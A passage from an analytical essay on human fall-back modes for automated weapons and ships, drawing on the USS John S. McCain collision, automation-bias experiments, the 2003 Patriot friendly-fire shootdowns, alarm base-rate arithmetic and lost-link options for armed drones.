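| Decide | 10 s | 50 s | 2.5 km | – |

Against the slower object, a person can take over with ten seconds to spare, but the ship's own missile also has to reach the object in that time. If the missile averages 1,000 metres per second, it meets the object two seconds after launch, only 2 km from the ship. If it missed, there would be little chance of a second shot.

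The budget also uses a single average time for every takeover. Some crews will be slower than others, and any crew will be slower on some nights. If takeovers average 50 seconds with a standard deviation of ten, about one in six will take longer than the 60 seconds available.

The takeover fails against the faster object, which arrives just as the officer finishes rebuilding the picture, before any check of its identity. Better supervision alone would not fix this, because an officer who already had a perfect picture would save 20 seconds but still need 30, five more than the ship has. The alarm would have to sound when the object was 36 km away to allow for all four steps and the same ten-second margin.

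If the sensors cannot give that much warning, somebody has to make the decision earlier. A commander could choose beforehand whether the weapon should fire automatically at anything that moves like a missile or hold fire when identification fails. Either way, a person has made a real decision, but about a type of situation rather than this particular object.

Bainbridge similarly argued that when a failure in an industrial plant develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can "buy time" with manual responses they have practised repeatedly. Although a navy cannot control how fast incoming missiles fly, it can avoid relying on a human takeover that nobody could complete in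 time.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Having enough time does not guarantee a successful takeover either. On 21 August 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had more than three minutes to regain control of the steering, which was working the whole time. They regained control too late, and the ship crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

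The main steering stations on the McCain were the helm on the bridge, the "lee helm" right beside it, and an emergency station near the stern called aft steering. In computer-assisted mode, the helmsman's orders passed through a steering computer, while backup manual mode used analogue circuits. Backup mode also changed the rules for transferring control between stations. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains that in this mode any station could take the steering without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it. This was deliberate, presumably so that a working station could take over from a damaged one.

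At about 4:36 that morning, as the ship approached the Singapore Strait in darkness, the captain ordered a change to backup manual. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* state that all the navigation and propulsion equipment was working properly, so no fault forced the change. At 5:19 the captain saw the helmsman struggling to hold course while also controlling speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the throttles at the lee helm. Splitting the work was reasonable, but nobody had planned or discussed it beforehand, and the ship was entering one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

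The crew moved one of the two throttles to the lee helm without trouble. Then, at 5:20:39, the steering moved there too, according to the accident report quoted in Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*. At the same moment, the steering mode changed from backup manual to computer-assisted. The rudder, which had been three degrees to the right to hold the ship on course, returned to the centre, and the ship began to drift left. The wheel no longer had any effect, so the helmsman reported a loss of steering.

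The captain ordered the ship to slow to ten knots and later to five. This made things worse, because the throttles were no longer linked and the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept turning at the 20-knot rate for another 68 seconds, which pushed the bow further to the left.

The crew also transferred the steering to the stern, and the rudder swung hard in the wrong direction. Naval Safety Command reports that aft steering was already set to 33 degrees left without its helmsman knowing, while Singapore's investigators describe the movement as a deliberate steering test. Control then moved back and forth between the bridge and the stern for 26 seconds. By the time the crew had turned the rudder to the right, less than a minute remained before the tanker hit the McCain, just before 5:24.

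A large red override button on the bridge would have returned steering to the helm, but nobody pressed it because the crew thought it sent control to aft steering. According to Singapore's report, aft steering takes control with a button of the same name, which may explain the confusion. In a finding reproduced by PassageMaker, the NTSB concluded that pressing the bridge button when the problem first appeared would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

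### How a fall-back mode became the hazard

The backup mode was intended to protect the ship if its steering computer failed. The McCain's computer had not failed, so the crew gained little from using the mode and gave up a safeguard. That safeguard was meant to prevent accidental transfers of steering control, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*.

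Using a fall-back mode every day, as Phalanx crews do, does not guarantee that a crew will handle it well. Backup manual was the usual steering configuration on the McCain, as Ralph Soule notes in a blog post on the accident report, yet after months of using it the crew still did not understand how control moved between stations. Sailors could qualify for the job without ever demonstrating such a transfer, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain it.

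The NTSB named the Navy's weak oversight as the main cause, because it led to poor training and procedures, and listed the backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The crew was also exhausted. The 14 people in the wheelhouse had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman reported no sleep the night before. But backup manual mode had removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of control, which a tired and poorly trained crew needs more than a rested, well-trained one does.

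A weapon crew could have the same accident. Suppose a ship's manual firing mode lets an officer at either of two consoles take over a launcher without the other officer's consent, so that a damaged console cannot block a shot. This would be useful if the ship were hit, but on an ordinary day one officer could take control by mistake while the other still thinks they have it. A safer design would require both officers to confirm a transfer as long as both consoles respond, and skip the confirmation only if one does not.

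The NTSB found that rearranging the McCain's controls so close to other ships increased the risk of an accident. In an emergency the crew may have no choice about when to switch to manual control, but a ship should make a planned switch in open water, and an air-defence battery should make one during a quiet period.

The Navy also changed the equipment. The NTSB had concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely, and sailors surveyed by the Navy overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes Bill Galinis, the admiral in charge of ship programmes, who called the old helm system "just overly complex". The Navy planned to install physical throttles on every destroyer with touch-screen throttles, starting in the summer of 2020. Task & Purpose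 reported that they would complement the touch screens rather than replace them. Anyone on the bridge can see a lever's position. On the McCain, the sight of one lever pulled back and the other still forward might have alerted somebody well before the 68 seconds were up.

Navy engineers also wanted the displays to be more alike, so that a sailor who moved to another ship of the same class would find the heading in the same place on the screen. The Navy introduced fixed watch schedules so that sailors could sleep at regular times.

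One of the NTSB's seven recommendations to the Navy, listed by gCaptain, was to issue permanent guidance that keeps these destroyers in computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. This would make backup manual a fall-back again and restore the safeguard for everyday steering. But crews would no longer use the backup mode in their normal work, so they would need to practise it separately.

### Skill decay and manual drills

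Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may perform like the beginner. The expert also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of supervisors, who would never have run the automated plants by hand as the first generation had.

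In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues studied how well such skills last by testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

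The study is more encouraging about hand skills than Bainbridge was, although it covered only 16 pilots, and airline pilots still land by hand regularly. It is less encouraging for air defence, where very little of the work is hand skill. Telling a returning jet from a missile by its height, speed and route is closer to navigating without a map. The link with mind-wandering also suggests that how people supervise affects what they retain. A crew might keep its skills longer if officers regularly had to identify a track themselves before seeing the computer's identification.

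The US Navy has already brought back one manual skill, navigating by the stars. It stopped teaching this to its officers in about 2006 because satellite navigation was far more accurate and much easier. It restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy could disrupt the satellite signals. A sextant needs no outside signal, so jamming cannot affect it. A good reading places a ship to within a mile or two, which is enough for crossing an ocean but not for steering through the Singapore Strait. But a sextant is useful only to someone who practises with it, and Bainbridge warned that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises.

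Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or using simulators if that was impractical. A basic simulator can teach people how a system behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to include general methods of finding out what is wrong as well as fixed responses to known faults.

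In a good drill for a destroyer, instructors might switch off automatic identification during an exercise without warning the crew. They would record how long the crew took to notice, to rebuild the picture and to identify each aircraft, and how many it misidentified. These measurements could then replace the assumed figures in the time budget. The first attempt would be the most informative, since the driving studies found that people are faster the second time. Times from a crew that has already run the drill twice that morning are a poor guide to how a crew would do at four in the morning after weeks of quiet. The drill should also include passing control from one console to another and back, because that step went wrong on the McCain.

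Switching off part of a ship's defences for such a drill at sea makes the ship more vulnerable, so the crew should practise in a safe area, with another ship covering for them, or in a simulator. Commanders should not try to keep people alert by making the real system fail more often because, as Bainbridge points out, operators would then stop trusting it.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most reliable automation may need the most training, because its operators rarely get to practise. A defence ministry that buys a very reliable system may expect to save money on training, but it would have to spend some of the savings on drills if it wants a working fall-back.

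### How many drones can one person take over?

The examples so far involve one crew and one ship. Armed forces also want one operator to supervise many drones, since they would save few people if each drone needed its own pilot. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Here $NT$ (neglect time) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and $IT$ (interaction time) is how long the operator must then spend on it. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can manage ten of them in rotation.

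People can supervise even more machines if they give orders to groups. In field exercises for OFFSET, a DARPA programme, single commanders directed swarms of 100 or more small drones and ground robots. But these results and the fan-out formula apply to supervision, where most machines can wait. In a fall-back, several drones may need a person at the same time, and some may be unable to wait.

Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, each drone needs a takeover once an hour on average, and each takeover lasts 50 seconds, as in the time budget above. The operator spends 1,000 seconds an hour on takeovers, or 28% of the time, which sounds comfortable. But if the requests come at random, the chance that at least one of the other 19 drones will need help during any given takeover is:

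$$1-e^{-19\times 50/3600}\approx 0.23$$

Another request would therefore interrupt almost one takeover in four. If the second drone has only 60 seconds, the operator will often reach it too late.

Assuming that requests arrive at random is also optimistic, because jamming, a faulty software update or a new type of decoy could affect all 20 drones at once. If the operator then handled them one after another, the last drone would wait almost 16 minutes for its takeover to begin. The operator could save time by noticing the alarm and assessing the situation once for the whole group, which takes 25 seconds, and then spending 25 seconds on each drone. Even so, the operator would complete only one takeover in the first minute and would need almost nine minutes to complete them all.

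One way round this is to give a single order to the whole group, such as "hold fire and return". This takes about as long for 20 drones as for one and puts them all in a safe state, but it does not let a person judge each target. Another option is to keep extra operators ready. If five drones might need individual decisions within the same minute, the unit needs about five operators and loses much of the saving in staff.

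Software could also rank the drones by urgency, so that the operator deals first with the one closest to firing. This would help if the ranking is right, but the fault that caused the fall-back might affect the ranking too. A simpler rule would be to limit how many drones may attack at once. For example, one operator could supervise 20 drones as they search, but let only one attack at a time.

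## Does a fall-back protect against automation bias?

Even a crew with the time and skill to take over will do so only if someone sees a reason to. If the operator has to call for the fall-back, they must first doubt the system, and an operator with automation bias doubts it too little. Such a fall-back is therefore least reliable when the system's output is wrong but plausible, which is when the crew most needs it.

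A fall-back that starts automatically, for instance when two sensors disagree, does not depend on the operator doubting the system, but the operator still has to take the alarm seriously. The bias can also persist after the fall-back starts. An officer who must now approve each target may approve whatever the computer recommends.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

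In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. The aid announced most of the events and told the students what to do, but it missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

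Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them.

On average, the students thought about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Despite this doubt, they often failed to check the aid when it mattered. Doubt did seem to help somewhat, since students who thought the aid made more mistakes tended to follow fewer wrong instructions. But an officer can believe that Patriot makes mistakes and still see no reason to suspect the particular track on the screen.

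The aid was still useful overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing it would have prevented the errors it caused but led to more errors elsewhere. A fall-back has the same drawback, because the crew temporarily loses the help of a machine that is usually right.

Professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, make these errors too. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulator study in which two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites evidence from radiologists and experienced pilots.

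### Are soldiers less prone to it?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The experimenters also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

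Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot are aware of its limits.

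This explanation is plausible, but the percentages include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who switches to the correct answer is using the advice well. The 16% could mean that people with the most background judged the AI accurately, or that they were too confident in their own eyesight.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked at right and wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. Only about half of these trials contained wrong advice, so the rates are roughly twice as high when counting only those trials. After adjusting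 for age, AI background and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated these rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. The young people in the public sample barely distinguished between the two.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that military training was the cause. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need advice less. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, however. The two surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025, and many people gained experience with AI in between.

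A more serious limitation for fall-backs is that the experiment could not test errors of omission. The cadets always received advice before they could change an answer, so they never had to notice a problem that the machine had missed. The experiment also could not test vigilance over long periods, because the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. Hawley recounts that after the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

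### Trusting the machine too little

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though the evidence favours relying on it. A crew with this tendency will fall back too often. A fall-back improves accuracy only when the machine has become less accurate than the crew that replaces it. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of aircraft and a crew working by hand mislabels 5%. Over 200 aircraft, an unnecessary fall-back would increase errors from two to ten. If a fault raised the classifier's error rate to 20%, the same fall-back would reduce errors from 40 to ten.

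Sometimes people should not take over. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the correct climb angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

It is hard to tell how common algorithm aversion is among soldiers. Kahn and colleagues report that West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But this measure seems to count everyone who received correct advice and kept their first answer, including those who had been right from the start. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so 44.4% would mean that the cadets rejected correct advice almost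 nine times out of ten. Participants scored 77% in practice, so they must often have had the right answer already, and the true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

Aversion may be most likely just after an accident. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a system less after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. A commander who has just seen a mistaken shootdown may therefore order a fall-back for every battery, including those whose equipment is working well.

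### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed the second of two British Tornado jets returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Both crew members died.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer an identification request. The criteria were broad because they had to cover missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. As the Tornado descended towards the base, its flight path matched them. It also failed to answer Patriot's encrypted identification request, probably because its equipment had lost power.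 The cockpit might not have shown this fault, and the crew seem to have thought the equipment was working.

The battery could not check the second, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft used because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it had no data link to its battalion headquarters and could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio. The crew therefore could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown a friendly jet returning.

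The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. The inquiry thought that Patriot might have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the accident had no single cause.

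The Patriot crew seems to have approved the attack on the Tornado. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of these, since the crew had a minute to decide. A fall-back mode would have given the crew the power to refuse the engagement, which they already had. They lacked evidence from outside their own battery, and the computer's label and the missing reply both pointed to the same wrong answer.

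*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that on 2 April a Patriot missile shot down the Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Commanders had kept launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, which gave them a pause before firing but no new way to check whether the missile on their screens was real. People who doubt a machine's report also need a way to test it.

Friendly flights also far outnumbered missiles in the war, which made Patriot's task unusually hard. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If Patriot had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. In fact, two of its 11 engagements were of friendly aircraft. The board thought Patriot's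 largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

The Army had some warning before the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley writes that there were anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, but that the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation of the shootdowns later said the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

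Afterwards the Army accepted that the system was not always right and added more oversight of decisions to fire. It also included similar incidents in training, and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and look for evidence for or against them. But Hawley noted in 2017 that the Army had not made the training much longer.

Other proposals aimed to prevent the wrong label. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. McCarthy reports that the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for all its failures. These measures are probably more dependable than asking a crew to spot a mistake within a minute, because they reduce the number of mistakes that reach the crew.

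### Aegis and USS Vincennes

Kahn and colleagues find that the US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot offer similar levels of automation, but that the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it requires the crew to assume that the contact is an enemy.

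Human control did not prevent a far deadlier mistake on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

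Researchers disagree about what kind of error this was. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Kahn is also the lead author of the comparison of Aegis and Patriot, which says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The second account seems more convincing. Aversion would mean the crew saw the correct data and preferred their own judgment, but people who expect an attack may misread a number without deciding to distrust the computer.

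A fall-back to human control would have achieved little on Vincennes, because people were already making the decision. The crew needed help to read the data correctly. A display that showed the word "climbing", or a second sailor who read out the altitude twice a few seconds apart, might have exposed the mistake.

A handful of accidents cannot show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer. The crew of Gettysburg also used Aegis and served in a Navy that prefers human judgment, and in 2024 they too mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat.

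### Why crews learn to ignore alarms

If operators do not doubt the machine often enough, a separate alarm could do it for them. The difficulty is that machine errors are usually rare, so even a good alarm will mostly be false. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations a day and two of them are wrong. An alarm catches 80% of the wrong ones but also goes off for 5% of the correct ones. On an average day, the results would be:

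| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations | 9.9 | 188.1 | 198 |
| Total | 11.5 | 188.5 | 200 |

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore:

$$\frac{1.6}{1.6+9.9}\approx 0.14$$

Only about one alarm in seven is real. There is a 47% chance that a new operator's first five alarms will all be false. If each alarm requires a five-minute check, the crew will spend almost an hour a day checking alarms, mostly to confirm that the machine was right. An operator who ignores every alarm saves that hour and is right 86% of the time, but lets through every error the alarm caught. Ignoring the alarms may still feel like good judgment based on experience.

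Making the machine more accurate worsens the problem, because a larger share of the alarms are then false. If only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, the alarm goes off almost as often, but only about one alarm in 13 points to an actual error.

The alarm's silence can also mislead operators. When the alarm doesn't sound, only about one recommendation in 470 is wrong, so an operator quickly learns to trust the recommendation. But about every two and a half days, a wrong recommendation will arrive without an alarm. An operator who has stopped checking will probably miss it, an error of omission.

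One remedy is to make the alarm less sensitive. If it went off for only 0.8% of correct recommendations and still caught 80% of the wrong ones, half of the alarms would be real, but a less sensitive alarm would probably catch fewer errors. Another option is to have a second sensor check each alarm before it reaches the crew. If this check removed nine out of ten false alarms and kept nine out of ten real ones, the crew would receive about 2.4 alarms a day, of which 1.4 would be real. This works only if the second sensor does not share the faults of the first.

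A partial fall-back, which requires human approval only for the aircraft that set off the alarm, would also make false alarms less disruptive. The crew would lose a few seconds on each one instead of the use of the whole system, so they would have less reason to ignore the alarms.

People can miss even a real alarm when others sound at the same time. In 2009, ice made the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 inconsistent, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and it crashed into the Atlantic. A stall warning sounded, but Kahn and colleagues write that a flurry of other alerts made it very hard for the pilots to understand what was happening. An alarm that tells a person to take control should therefore sound different from routine alerts, and the system should delay less important alerts until that person has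 taken over.

### Which remedies work?

Most remedies for automation bias do not need a fall-back mode, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Remedy | Evidence | Needs a fall-back mode? |
|---|---|---|
| A second person, or a prompt to check | No significant effect in students | No |
| Teaching people about the bias | Fewer errors of commission, but no effect on omission | No |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Promising, but not compared directly with judging afterwards | No |
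| Practising with machine failures | Indirect support | No, unless the crew also practises taking over |
| Scheduled manual periods | People noticed more failures afterwards | Yes |
| Making people answerable for accuracy | Helped students, but had no significant effect on pilots | No |

The first two results come from another experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In training, some learned that they could check the aid, others learned that they must, and a third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Working with a second person, seeing the prompt and being told that they must check made no significant difference. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but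 missed as many unannounced events.

This finding weakens the case for fall-back plans that rely on a second crew member or an "Are you sure?" message to catch a wrong target. The second person in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so someone with no other task might have helped more, but crew members in combat usually have other tasks too.

People who judge first commit to an answer before the machine can influence them. Horowitz and Kahn used this order, as did the West Point study, but neither compared it with showing the advice first. In the West Point study, members of the public followed about 18% of the wrong advice they received, whereas Skitka's students, who saw the instruction first, followed about 65%. The two tasks were so different that the order may explain only part of the gap. Judging first might also help officers keep their skills, but it is practical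 only for slow aircraft and routine tracks, not for a supersonic missile.

Practising with machine failures should teach crews what a wrong answer looks like. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 research review which found that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Instructors could therefore vary the machine's accuracy in a simulator, so that crews never get used to it being right. However, Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that training does not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. Such training might have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado to recognise false alarms, but they still would have had no link to the wider air picture.

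A scheduled period of manual control is the most direct use of a fall-back mode, and it avoids the central difficulty because it starts without anyone having to doubt the machine. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes and then handed it back to the computer. Afterwards, they noticed significantly more of the automation's failures.

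An air-defence crew could identify every aircraft by hand for ten minutes of each watch, with the same precautions as in a manual drill. The computer would keep making its own identifications but hide them until the period ended. The crew could then compare the two sets and learn where the computer tends to go wrong and where they do. The comparison would also give commanders an estimate of both error rates, which they need to judge when a fall-back is worthwhile.

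The evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat identification task with 52 students. Those whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students accountable for their performance.

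In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, although pilots who already felt accountable seemed to do better. Pilots may feel responsible for their aircraft whatever an experimenter tells them, which would leave little room for improvement. The same could be true of many military officers.

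How officers use a fall-back also depends on what they must answer for. If the Army punishes officers only for shooting down friendly aircraft, officers have a reason to switch out of automatic mode at the slightest doubt, and a missile may get through while they check. A fair assessment would also count the missiles that a crew was too slow to stop.

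## What should happen when the link to the operator is lost?

When an uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its operator, there is nobody on board to hold fire, whereas a Patriot crew that loses contact with headquarters can still do so from its own console. Until the link returns, the operator cannot take over, however alert and well trained, and the aircraft can only follow a plan that somebody made earlier.

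The link also tends to fail when a person would be most useful. Armed forces jam radio signals around what they most want to protect, so a drone is likely to lose contact near a defended target, where there may also be decoys, smoke and civilians. ARI considers jamming the strongest military case for autonomy, because a drone that depends on its operator is useless once jammed. But ARI thinks the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is also highest under jamming, because nobody can recall the weapon.

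Sometimes a link fails in only one direction. The command link carries orders to the aircraft, and the return link carries back its video, position and condition. An operator who has lost only the return link may still be able to send orders, but cannot see what effect those orders will have. The operator can reasonably order the aircraft to hold fire in that situation, but not to attack.

Designers also have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. Radio links often drop out for a second or two, so a drone that starts its fall-back plan after two seconds will keep abandoning its mission unnecessarily. If it waits 30 seconds, a drone flying at 300 km/h will cover 2.5 km with nobody in control. A sensible compromise is to immediately suspend permission to fire but wait longer before changing course.

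### What a weapon can do without its operator

| Option | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position and wait for the link | Uses up fuel and makes the drone an easy target | Low until the fuel runs out |
| Return to base | The enemy can send drones home just by jamming them, or follow them to their base | Low if the drone can still navigate |
| Continue against a target a person has chosen | Small, although nobody can redirect the attack | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive |
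| Select new targets | The smallest, as the drone keeps fighting | The highest, as nobody can correct a wrong identification |
| Disarm or self-destruct | Loses the weapon, and perhaps the aircraft | Usually low, apart from falling wreckage and explosives that fail to disarm |

A good plan will usually combine several of these responses. An armed surveillance drone might circle for ten minutes, head home if the link has not returned, and come down in an empty valley if it runs short of fuel. Small attack drones have fewer choices because many cannot land safely. The plan also needs updating during the flight, since a route home that was safe in the morning may by the afternoon cross airspace covered by an air-defence crew that is quick to fire.

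Letting the machine select new targets is the only option that gives it a decision the operator would otherwise have made. It is also the most tempting option for a commander whose drones keep returning with their weapons unused.

### The Reaper that would not come back

On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to DVIDS's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed US Air Force aircraft brought it down in a remote part of the north. It hit a mountainside, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries or damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing Pentagon documents released by WikiLeaks, adds that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. Operators had repeatedly tried to regain control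 before an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram to shoot it down.

The Air Force did not know at the time why the operators had lost "positive control". Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains this term as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. Drones of this type normally carry a pre-programmed route to follow if the link fails, but whatever plan this one carried did not keep it inside Afghanistan.

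The fall-back that worked was a crewed aircraft. Conditions favoured it because the Reaper was flying a steady course over empty country in US-controlled airspace. A fighter could not have followed the Reaper so easily through enemy air defences, and no air force could send a fighter after each of several hundred small drones.

Returning to base also depends on the aircraft still working. An MQ-1 Predator, a smaller relative of the Reaper, lost its return link in April 2009 while carrying a Hellfire missile. It did not return, and searchers found the wreckage the next day, downwind of its last reported position (U.S. Air Force, 2009). Another Predator lost its return link three weeks later and did not return either. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) put the loss at about $3.9 million and noted that nobody had found a crash site. A lost link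 may be the first visible sign of a wider failure, such as a loss of electrical power, that also stops the aircraft from following its plan. The parts that make a weapon safe therefore need to be as independent as possible of the parts that run the link.

### What the law on mines requires

Governments made rules for weapons that nobody controls long before drones existed. A 1907 Hague treaty forbade laying unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes if they missed.

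These are in effect lost-link rules. The drafters accepted that they could not ban such mines, so they required each one to become harmless once people lost control of it. However, the treaty applied only if every country in a war had joined it, and *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since. But the article finds that the treaty influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their accepted practice.

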